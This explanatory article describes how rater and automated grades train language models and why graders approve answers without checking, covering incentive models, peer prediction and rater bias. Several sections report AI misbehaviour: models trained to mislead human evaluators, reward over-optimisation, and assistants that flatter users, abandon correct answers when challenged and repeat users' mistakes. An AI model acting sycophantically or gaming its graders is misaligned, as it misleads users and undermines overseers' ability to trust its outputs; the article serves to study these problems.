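# How human and automated graders shape what AI models learn to say, and why graders approve without checking

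## How a grade becomes a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train them further on grades. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a paid worker, a user, another model or a short program. The model learns to produce answers that the grader scores highly, which can differ from what the developers wanted.

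Suppose a paid rater has three minutes to judge a long answer about the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer reads well and names a source, but the dose is wrong. She skims it, sees nothing odd and approves it. Her approval goes into a dataset, and after training the model gives more answers that read well and name sources, but her approval contains no information that would correct the dose.

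The scene is invented, but the working conditions are real. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported that contractors who graded answers for Google faced deadlines as short as three minutes and judged subjects such as medication doses without specific expertise. In its guidelines, Google asked them to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its models' output and that it has other ways of promoting accuracy, so Alba's reporting is evidence about how raters work but does not show how their ratings affected Bard. In a survey by CWA, an American trade union, more than half of the workers who receive an estimated time for each task said that it is often too short to do the task accurately.

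### From output to update

How grades train a model is easiest to see in InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much the contractors would like the answer.

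In the last step, the policy (the model under training) answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, then made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The raters' judgments affected the policy only through the reward model, which applied whatever pattern it had found in them to answers no rater had read.

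This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers in fields such as mathematics. Lambert says RLHF mostly teaches the model style and hard-to-quantify tastes.

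### Verdicts, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

Graders give their opinion in two main forms. An accept/reject verdict concerns a single answer. For instance, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) asked people how confident they were that an answer was correct and counted anything above 50% as approval. A pairwise comparison records only which of two answers the grader prefers, so one answer wins even when both are wrong. Rankings can be broken down into pairwise comparisons, so four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

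To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% with no gap, 73% if the first answer is one point ahead, and 88% if it is two points ahead. For each pair that raters have judged, the reward model incurs a loss of $-\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$, which is 0.13 if it scored the winner two points higher and 2.13 if it scored the loser two points higher. Over many thousands of pairs, training adjusts the scores to best predict the raters' choices.

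Adding ten points to every Bradley-Terry score would change none of these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero and no value that separates right answers from wrong ones. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations. The raters whose choices shaped their scores agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of raters whose choices they had not been trained on with about 70% accuracy.

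Careless raters affect the scores differently depending on how they are careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose careful raters would choose A 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 points. If 40% of the labels are coin flips, A wins only 74% of the time and the gap shrinks to about one point. A still scores higher, but the signal is weaker. Carelessness does more damage in accept/reject tasks, where a rater who saves effort by always clicking "accept" makes errors that all go in the same direction. The same happens in comparisons when many raters share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

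### The graders in use

Paid raters can judge tone, clarity and whether an answer follows the instructions, and given time and expertise they can check facts. Under pressure they judge by appearances instead. Wen and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, note that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

Users also grade answers, by clicking a thumbs-up or by choosing between two answers on a public site such as Chatbot Arena. A user knows better than any contractor what they meant to ask, but people often ask because they do not know the answer. Wen and colleagues also note that this feedback frequently comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it.

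Where human verdicts cost too much, developers use models. A reward model can score millions of answers, but it relies only on its training comparisons and can't separately check whether a claim is true. A language-model judge is more flexible because a developer can tell it in plain words what to look for. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used one to produce training data for a reward model, so a machine supplied the preferences that human raters had supplied for InstructGPT. They had the judge compare each pair four times with the answers in random order, averaged the results, dropped the close calls and kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length. These precautions suggest that an answer's position and length can sway such a judge, though neither is a measure of quality.

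A rubric is a list of criteria written for a particular prompt, such as whether the answer gives the maximum dose or mentions kidney disease. The judge marks the answer against each criterion, which narrows the judge's task and makes grading more consistent. However, the policy isn't penalized for errors that no criterion covers.

Rule-based checkers grade answers without relying on opinion. Guo and colleagues required the model to give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format that a program could verify, and they ran its code against prepared test cases. Tone and flattery do not affect these checks. However, the mathematics check covers only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, and the code check covers only the tested inputs. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable check is hard to build for tasks like writing.

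### Two ways to optimise

Once every answer has a score, a developer could train for the highest average score and nothing else. In practice most RLHF pipelines add a brake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on language models, penalised the policy for moving too far from the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues kept such a penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped doing so. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the policy $\pi$ maximises

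$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

for answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures drift: it is zero if the policy gives every answer the same probability as the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and it grows as the two part ways. The number $\beta$ stands for optimisation pressure. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, so in their formula a large $\beta$ means less pressure.)

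The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. If the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher, that answer's share rises from 20% to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and to 65% at $\beta = 2$. If it scores the correct answer one point higher instead, the wrong answer's share falls to 3% at $\beta = 2$. Real training only approximates this policy. A developer can also favor high-scoring answers without retraining, by drawing $N$ answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ has much the same effect as increasing $\beta$.

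Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, changes how the algorithm decides that a score is high. PPO needs a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $A_i$, the advantage, sets how strongly the update pushes the model toward or away from answer $i$. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual version with a checker, where $r_i$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. Guo and colleagues drew 16 answers per question. If four of the 16 pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If only one passes, it gets 3.9, even if the checker passed it by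 mistake. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO can also include the drift penalty. Guo and colleagues used it to train R1-Zero, their first reasoning model, at a weight of only 0.001. Every 400 steps, they replaced the reference model, from which drift is measured, with the current policy. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics and grades it with a rule-based checker, omits the penalty.

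### True quality, the human verdict and the proxy

So far, "grade" has meant three different quantities, and Wen and colleagues give each its own symbol. The true reward, $R^*$, is what the developers want, such as a program that works. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic proxy that the algorithm maximises.

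In Wen and colleagues' programming task, true correctness, the human verdict and the proxy were measured differently. A program counted as truly correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. The human verdict came from a student who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. As a proxy for that verdict, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs in roughly that way. The proxy's correlation with the human verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63), whereas true correctness correlated with the human verdict at only 0.49. A proxy can therefore reproduce a grader's judgments well, including the mistaken ones. The team designed the experiment to test whether training against such proxies makes people easier to mislead.

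Even $R^*$ only approximates correctness, since a program may pass 34 tests and fail on a 35th input. Many comparisons have no correct answer. Liu and colleagues point out that two raters may legitimately prefer different replies, and cite estimates of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets. An approval can be called false only where something determines whether the answer was right.

Where something does, a grader can go wrong in two directions. A false approval is a positive verdict on a wrong answer, and a false rejection is a negative verdict on a right one. Imagine a grader who judges 100 answers:

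| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approves | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Grader rejects | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader approves, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the grader rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The share of approvals that go to wrong answers is a separate figure, here 12 of 66, or 18%, and it depends on the policy as much as on the grader. On a harder batch with only 20 right answers in 100, the same grader with the same error rates would approve 42 answers, of which 24, or 57%, would be wrong. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a rater who approved the original 100 answers without reading them would be correct 60 times, with a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%.

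### Four views of where the trouble lies

The incentives view is that raters approve without checking because checking takes effort and the company that pays them cannot directly observe the quality of their work. The judgement view is that even raters who do their best prefer agreeable and confident answers, and reward them. Critics of relying on approval hold that the mistake is to train on anyone's opinion of an answer when an automatic check could test the answer itself. The optimisation view, which Shapira and colleagues put in mathematical form, is that the decisive step comes after grading, when training magnifies any bias in the grader's scores.

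## The view that graders approve because checking does not pay

On the incentives view, a rater may approve an answer without checking it because she earns the same either way, rather than out of carelessness. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party chooses an action that nobody else observes and someone else bears most of the consequences. If this view is right, changing what raters earn for care could achieve a lot more than telling them to be careful, which will achieve little.

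### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that checking an answer costs the rater $c$, that a share $e$ of the answers is wrong, and that she earns a bonus $b$ for each error she catches. Suppose also that a check always finds the error if there is one. If she approves without checking, she gets her usual pay. If she checks, she gets her usual pay minus $c$, and with probability $e$ she gets $b$ as well. So checking pays only when

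$$e \times b > c$$

If checking an answer takes two minutes and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, $c$ is $0.50. For checking to pay, the bonus has to exceed $10 if 5% of the answers are wrong, and $100 if 0.5% are wrong. Better models therefore make unchecked approval more tempting. The rater can reach this conclusion without knowing $e$, because she will notice that nearly everything she checks is fine.

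The developer's bill doesn't have to grow as the model improves, since the expected bonus is about 50 cents per task at either error rate. But the developer must set the bonus without knowing the error rate, and a bonus large enough for last month's model may be too small for this month's. The payments also become larger and less frequent. At an error rate of 0.5%, the rater earns $100 about once in 200 tasks but has to check all 200. If she dislikes risk, or needs the money this week, $100 will not be enough. A bonus of that size also tempts raters to report errors that aren't there, so somebody has to verify every rejection.

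Two realistic changes increase the bonus needed. If a check finds only half of the errors, the bonus at a 5% error rate has to exceed $20 instead of $10. Rejecting an answer also often takes more work than approving it, because the rater has to explain what is wrong. If the explanation costs her another $0.75, the bonus must cover that too. Without any bonus, a careful rater who finds an error ends up $1.25 worse off than a colleague who approved the same answer without reading it.

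### The verifier's dilemma

Researchers who study blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central authority, call this problem the verifier's dilemma. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse a system in which a prover trains a machine-learning model for a reward and verifiers re-run parts of the training to confirm that the prover did the work. If the system deters cheating, no rational prover cheats, and because checking takes computing power, a verifier does best to report "success" without checking. But if no verifier checks, nothing deters cheating.

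Zhao and colleagues prove this as a theorem. They assume that verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", that honest work always passes an honest check, and that checking has a positive cost. Under these assumptions, no payment rule produces a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers all act honestly. (In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and in a pure-strategy one nobody randomises.) If the prover is honest, an honest check always returns "success", so a verifier who reports "success" without checking collects the same payment and saves the cost of the check.

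A second theorem covers the case where cheating is rare but does happen. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that a prover cheats, $M$ the cost of the whole training run and $T$ the number of stages in it. Let $v_+$ be the most a verifier can earn by finding a cheat and $v_0$ what she expects to earn when the work passes. Then she does strictly better by not checking whenever

$$0 < \epsilon < \frac{M}{T(v_+ - v_0)}$$

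Here $M/T$ is the cost of checking one stage and $v_+ - v_0$ is the gain from catching a cheat, so this is the earlier condition in different notation. Any bonus the designer fixes will be too small to make checking worthwhile if the error rate is low enough.

The impossibility theorem does not apply directly to grading language models. A prover decides whether to cheat by guessing whether anyone will check, but a model can give a wrong answer without making such a guess, so its error rate doesn't fall to zero just because raters are vigilant. The second theorem still applies because it takes the error rate as given.

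Training could still create a slower version of the same loop. If training removes the errors that raters catch, the error rate falls until it reaches $c/b$, which is about 5% with a $10 bonus and a 50-cent check. Raters then no longer gain by checking, so the remaining errors persist. This is only an extrapolation from the formula, but blockchain designers have encountered something similar. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes a system for verifying machine-learning computations that settles into an equilibrium where provers sometimes cheat and verifiers sometimes check, each with a constant probability.

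They also point out that the dilemma does little harm where checks take almost no effort. Verifying an ordinary Bitcoin block takes so little computation that participants may do it even when it is slightly against their interest. So a developer could also make checks easier, for instance by asking the model to quote the passage that supports each claim.

### Planted errors

Zhao and colleagues favour planting known errors as a remedy. Suppose a developer plants them in 4% of the tasks and deducts a penalty of $P$ from any rater who approves one. Approving everything unread then costs the rater an average of $0.04P$ per task, which exceeds the 50-cent cost of checking when $P$ is above $12.50. Checking would still pay if real errors were one in a thousand, or absent, because the calculation doesn't depend on their rate.

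This works only if raters cannot tell the planted tasks from the ordinary ones. It also depends on what a rater must do to get credit for finding one. In Zhao and colleagues' design, the prover secretly selects random training stages and runs them slightly differently, in a way that leaves the result valid. These stages serve as flags, and verifiers earn a reward for each one they find. There are two types of flag, and the verifier must say which type she has found. Otherwise she could report "flag" whenever the ordinary check failed, without looking into why. The impossibility theorem also does not apply to these more detailed reports, because it covers only reports of "success" or "fail". The equivalent for a rater would be to mark the sentence that contains the error instead of just clicking "reject".

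They recommend rewards well above the break-even point. If a share $f$ of the stages carries flags, the reward for finding one should exceed $(2/f + 1)$ times the cost of re-running a stage. In their experiments 20% of the stages are flagged, which makes the threshold 11 times the cost. With 4% planted and a 50-cent check, the same rule would give $25.50. At that level the expected reward is twice the expected cost of honest verification, which leaves a margin in case some provers do cheat. Their experiments use small image-recognition models on a single computer, so they don't show how people respond.

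Zhao and colleagues describe a further problem that also applies outside blockchains. If the designer plants a training run that is fake from beginning to end, a verifier can expose it by checking a single stage, so she has no reason to check as many stages as the rules require. Raters could likewise learn to check too little. If the planted errors are obvious, such as a wrong capital city, a rater who skims will catch them all and pass every test, but still approve answers with a subtly wrong dose or a misquoted statute. To prevent this, the developer has to plant errors as subtle as the ones that matter, which requires knowing what those look like.

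### Coin flips and blanket approval

A lazy rater's behavior depends on the form of the task. When two answers are compared in random order, neither choice is a safe default, so a rater who doesn't read them has to either guess, which only weakens the training signal, or fall back on a shortcut.

In accept/reject grading, approving is a safe default, and it gets safer as the model improves. If 95% of the answers are right, a rater who approves everything is accurate 95% of the time. A careful rater who catches 80% of the wrong answers but mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones is accurate 94.25% of the time. A developer who paid bonuses for overall accuracy would therefore pay the first rater more. Hiring more raters averages out random guesses, but it can't correct for blanket approval if all the raters have the same reason to approve.

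### Contracts for raters whose effort is hidden

Liu and colleagues, whose coin-flipping rater was described above, ask what a company can do about the noisy kind of laziness. They use a principal-agent model, the standard economic tool for moral hazard. The company (the principal) offers a contract, and the rater (the agent) then chooses what share $\eta$ of the pairs to judge carefully, flipping a coin on the rest. Raising $\eta$ takes effort, and the last few percentage points take at least as much as the first few. The company wants a high $\eta$ but can only estimate it from a sample of $n$ pairs.

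One way to estimate it is to have an expert judge the same pairs and count how often the two agree. The trouble is that careful people disagree about preferences. If $p$ is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does, the probability of agreement is

$$\frac{1 + s\,\eta}{2}, \qquad s = \text{average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

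The number $s$ measures how much the expert's verdict reveals about the rater's care. On close calls where a careful rater and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring the better answer, $s$ is 0.16. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who flips a coin on every pair, so it takes a large sample to tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any such test could achieve on four real preference datasets. On three, the test needed between 100 and 500 inspected pairs to reach a reasonable error rate, even if it could use the true preference probabilities. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, it needed far fewer. They imagine a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week and is assessed weekly. The company would have to re-examine a few hundred of her labels each time. If it can afford experts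 for that, it could hire them to do the labelling instead, but it would then have to find someone to assess the experts.

The alternative is self-consistency monitoring. The company shows the rater some pairs twice and counts how often she gives the same verdict both times. Her taste no longer matters, because the company compares her with herself. The agreement formula is the same, except that $s$ becomes $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ allows for honest changes of mind. In the main simulations, $\delta$ is 0.02. A fully careful rater repeats her verdict 99% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 89% of the time, and a coin-flipper does so 50% of the time.

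These results depend on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always approves will repeat her verdict 100% of the time, and so will one who always picks the longer answer. Both would look more diligent than a careful rater who sometimes changes her mind. Self-consistency monitoring can therefore detect noise, but not blanket approval or a fixed shortcut. A company that paid for consistency alone would give its raters a reason to adopt a shortcut.

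Within the model, the company still has to turn the monitoring signal into pay. A binary contract pays a base salary, plus a bonus if the rater passes a test, such as repeating her verdict on at least 90 of 100 duplicated pairs. A linear contract pays in proportion to the number of pairs she passes. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company could observe $\eta$ directly. The company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks as the monitored sample grows:

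| Contract | Shortfall is proportional to | Effect of raising $n$ from 100 to 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary bonus | $1/\sqrt{I\,n\log n}$ | Falls to about 44% of its former size |
| Linear pay | $1/(I\,n)$ | Falls to 25% of its former size |

The quantity $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one monitored pair reveals about $\eta$. In this model it equals $s^2/(1 - s^2\eta^2)$. For a rater who is careful on 90% of pairs, $I$ is about 0.026 with the expert in the example above and about 4.3 with self-consistency, so one duplicated pair provides as much information as roughly 165 expert-reviewed pairs. The example uses answers unusually close in quality, and the advantage of self-consistency is smaller where they differ clearly.

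The binary bonus does worse because it concentrates the incentive near the threshold. A rater well above the threshold gains almost nothing from extra care, and one far below it has almost no chance of passing. A sensible rater aims somewhat above the threshold and accepts some risk of missing it through bad luck, and the company has to compensate her for that risk. Linear pay rewards each additional careful judgement. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can close the gap at a faster rate than the linear one, though another contract might do better by a constant factor.

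All of this assumes that raters dislike risk. If they care only about average pay, and the company can set payments without limits, a linear contract reaches the ideal no matter how few pairs the company monitors. But when monitoring gives a weak signal, pay must depend strongly on the pass rate. In the close-call example, pay would have to respond about six times as strongly under expert review as under self-consistency monitoring. A rater who had an unlucky week might then owe the company money, and few employers could enforce that debt. The contract results come from mathematics and simulation, and Liu and colleagues didn't test them by paying raters in different ways.

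### Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Planted errors need an answer key, which many comparisons lack. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to work without one. These rules score each rater by how her reports relate to those of other raters. The simplest, output agreement, pays a rater when her verdict matches another rater's.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that output agreement, which rewards raters for matching each other, encourages them to over-report the majority verdict. Suppose a rater finds a subtle error that a second careful rater would catch only 40% of the time. Her chance of a match is 40% if she rejects the answer and 60% if she approves it, so she does better not to report the error. Output agreement rewards honesty only if, whichever verdict a rater reaches, a colleague is most likely to have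 reached the same one.

A more refined rule, correlated agreement, subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. The rater gains a point if her verdict matches a colleague's on the same task and loses a point if it matches the colleague's verdict on a different task. If everyone approves everything, the gains and losses cancel and everyone scores zero. If 5% of the answers are wrong and two raters check perfectly, they agree on every shared task, but their verdicts on different tasks match 90.5% of the time by chance, so each scores 0.095 per task on average. A point must then be worth more than $5.26 to cover a 50-cent check, or more than $50 if only 0.5% of the answers are wrong. The verifier's dilemma therefore returns when errors are rare, because raters who nearly always agree reveal little by agreeing. *It Takes Two* identifies a related problem in rules that use logarithms, whose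 payments grow without limit as cheating becomes rarer. It proposes a mechanism that combines peer comparison with planted flags.

A deeper objection is that raters can agree about things other than quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) starts from a known weakness of peer prediction, which always has equilibria in which nobody's report carries useful information. If none of your colleagues has read the essay, reading it will not help you match them. Newer rules were meant to make honest reporting the best-paid equilibrium, so that raters would choose it over the lazy ones. The paper shows that this depends on the unrealistic assumption that each rater can observe only one thing about each item. In practice, someone who glances at an essay can see its length, its formatting and a few grammatical mistakes, and so can her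 colleagues.

Their proof applies to any payment rule that works without advance knowledge of how raters' observations are distributed. Suppose that a signal that takes effort to observe, such as whether the argument is sound, happens to follow the same statistical pattern as one that takes no effort, such as length. The rule pays the same for both because it uses only the raters' reports. If all the raters report the effortless signal, they avoid the work of reading, and each is better off than if they had all been honest.

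Suppose that raters are scored by correlated agreement, that half of the answers are long, and that all the raters approve long answers and reject short ones. They agree on every shared task and match by chance on half of the others, so each scores 0.5 per task, about five times what the perfect checkers scored. Their ratings also consistently train the reward model to prefer longer answers. Results with real people are mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants reported truthfully under such rules, and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

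Their own proposal doesn't compare raters with their colleagues. With some probability $p$, a trusted evaluator also grades the item, and the rater's pay depends on how well she agrees with the evaluator. Otherwise she gets a fixed amount. Checking pays if $p$ times the extra amount a careful rater earns over a skimmer on a spot-checked item is greater than the cost of her extra effort. If careful work earns $5 more than skimming on a spot-checked item and the extra effort costs the rater 50 cents, the evaluator has to grade more than 10% of items.

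Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding peer prediction to spot checks does not reduce the number of spot checks needed, even though it draws on extra information. This holds for all the general-purpose peer-prediction rules they examined. The combined system also gives a weaker guarantee. It makes honest reporting the best-paid equilibrium, whereas with spot checks alone, honesty is each rater's best choice whatever the others do. Peer prediction rewards raters for doing what other raters do, so when the others are lazy, the spot checks have to outweigh the peer payments as well as the effort of rating honestly.

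The result comes from research on students who grade one another's work, and some of its assumptions fit paid raters less well. Gao and colleagues treat rewards as free, like marks and badges, and minimise only the number of spot checks, whereas a company that pays cash has to minimise the total bill. Random spot checks are also a weak deterrent when errors are rare. If an evaluator reviews 10% of verdicts and 5% of answers are wrong, a rater who approves without reading is caught on one task in 200, and the penalty must exceed $100 to make checking pay. With planted errors, a much smaller penalty is enough because each one tests whether the rater checked.

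A good scoring rule can fail to encourage honesty because of how a company converts scores into money. Most peer-prediction rules guarantee that honesty maximises a rater's average score. Zhang and colleagues show that honesty may no longer be the best strategy if the company pays a bonus only above some cutoff, because the rater then cares about her chance of clearing the cutoff, not her average. For example, some rules give a higher score for matching another rater on a rare verdict. Under one of these, a rater who always reports the rarest verdict has a lower average than an honest rater but a better chance of the top score on any given question. The company can make honesty the best strategy again by using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, so that a higher average always means a better chance of winning. But this adds luck to the payments, which makes them a less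 precise measure of effort.

### Pleasing the reviewer

Spot checks depend on a trustworthy reviewer. If the reviewer is another hurried employee and the rater is paid for agreeing with him, she should report whatever she expects him to say. Suppose she finds an error that she thinks he has a 30% chance of noticing. Rejecting the answer gives her a 30% chance of agreement, and approving it gives her 70%. If he approves 97% of answers, she can agree with him 97% of the time by approving every answer without reading it. This is rater sycophancy, and it resembles what happens to a model in training, which is also rewarded for predicting its grader.

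The pressure is stronger when a rejected task means no pay. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. Citing three of them, they report that the threat of non-payment leads workers in poorer countries to set aside their own cultural judgement and guess "what the requester wants", which they call performative alignment. The finding concerns data workers in general, many of whom label images or offensive language, and it doesn't show how often they approve factual errors. But it indicates that raters adjust their verdicts to suit the person who controls their pay, as the incentives view predicts.

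In their review, Munir and colleagues also find that people increasingly check labels suggested by a machine instead of producing their own, and that they are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. A defender of the incentives view could attribute this to the extra work, but the review describes it as anchoring, a bias in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements toward it. People can be subject to anchoring even when they are trying their best.

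The review also reports that choosing workers for speed lowers quality, and that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material. The first finding fits the incentives view well. The second is harder to explain if only money counts as an incentive, since volunteers apparently check without being paid. People who care about a subject may find checking less of a burden, or they may know more. Either way, a developer might gain as much from choosing different raters as from paying the same ones differently.

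### Deadlines, tools and rules in practice

Evidence about working conditions at AI companies is less complete than the theory. Alba reported three-minute deadlines at Google, which can make checking far more expensive for raters. If a proper check takes five minutes and the task expires after three, the rater may lose the fee for the whole task.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the reward-model developer Skywork AI, describes a more demanding protocol. Human annotators may consult search engines, general AI assistants and specialised models for mathematics or code. They must use a search engine for tasks that involve fact-checking, and for code they instruct a language model to run the program and verify that it works. They may not rely entirely on language models, and they remain responsible for the final judgement. The pairs they label then guide language models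 that label a much larger set, and a second stage that relies on models alone expands the dataset to 26 million pairs. Errors that the annotators let through can therefore spread well beyond the pairs they graded.

In the simple model, tools like these lower the cost of a check, but they also let the rater accept the tool's verdict instead of checking the answer herself. Suppose an assistant takes 5 cents' worth of the rater's time, finds 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms. If 5% of answers are wrong, a bonus of $1.67 is enough to make her consult it. However, only about 2% of the answers that the assistant passes are wrong. Checking one of those herself costs 50 cents, so the bonus would have to exceed $24 to make her do it, compared with $10 before she had the assistant. A rule against full reliance on AI requires that second check anyway, but the company has little chance of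 knowing whether she did it unless it plants errors that the assistant misses.

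## The view that people sincerely prefer agreeable and confident answers

Bonuses, planted errors and spot checks give raters a reason to try harder. This improves the grades only if trying harder makes raters judge better, and on the judgement view it often doesn't, because people like answers that agree with them and trust answers that sound sure. A rater can read every line, approve a wrong answer and sincerely believe she has done her job well. Paying such a rater more to be careful would lead her to read more, but she would still make the same mistakes.

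### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors that people find in it. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some answers, and cautious and unsure in others. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then marked each answer for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully annotated 300 of the answers themselves.

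| Style of answer | Share with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are based on about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for the small sample to explain.

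Other crowdworkers scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with the errors that the first group had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers tend to sound more assured. Scores also rose with length, until the answers became repetitive.

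These raters seem to have been attentive. They all had perfect approval records, and their median pay was above £13 an hour. Hosking and colleagues also planted answers to a different prompt, and raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But raters could catch such obvious mismatches by skimming. They also earned a fixed 60 pence for each pair they checked for errors, so every search lowered their hourly wage. A defender of the incentives view could argue that this alone explains the low error counts.

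That view does not easily explain why tone changed the counts, since a false date takes as long to look up in a confident answer as in a hesitant one. Perhaps raters used tone to decide which answers to check. Effort and judgement would then be hard to separate, because a rater who saves effort has to decide which checks to skip, and a confident tone leads her to skip ones that are needed.

Raters correctly marked the planted answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though attaching an answer to the wrong question doesn't make it false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of an answer and that this opinion affects every more specific judgement.

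### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied the other preference, for agreement. They tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on four tasks. All five are long out of date, but later studies still use the tests.

The first task asked assistants for feedback on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem. They were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it. Claude 2 responded to a correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space by calling it a strong scientific argument when the user liked it, but said that it rested on a flawed premise when the user didn't.

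In the second task, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 then changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions, including those it had answered correctly.

In the third task, the user hinted at an answer but said they were unsure. A wrong hint reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The last task used 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly. When the user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analysis without correcting it.

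These results establish that the assistants were sycophantic but not that raters had made them so. To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had used to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the rater's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a weighted sum of the features as the score gap:

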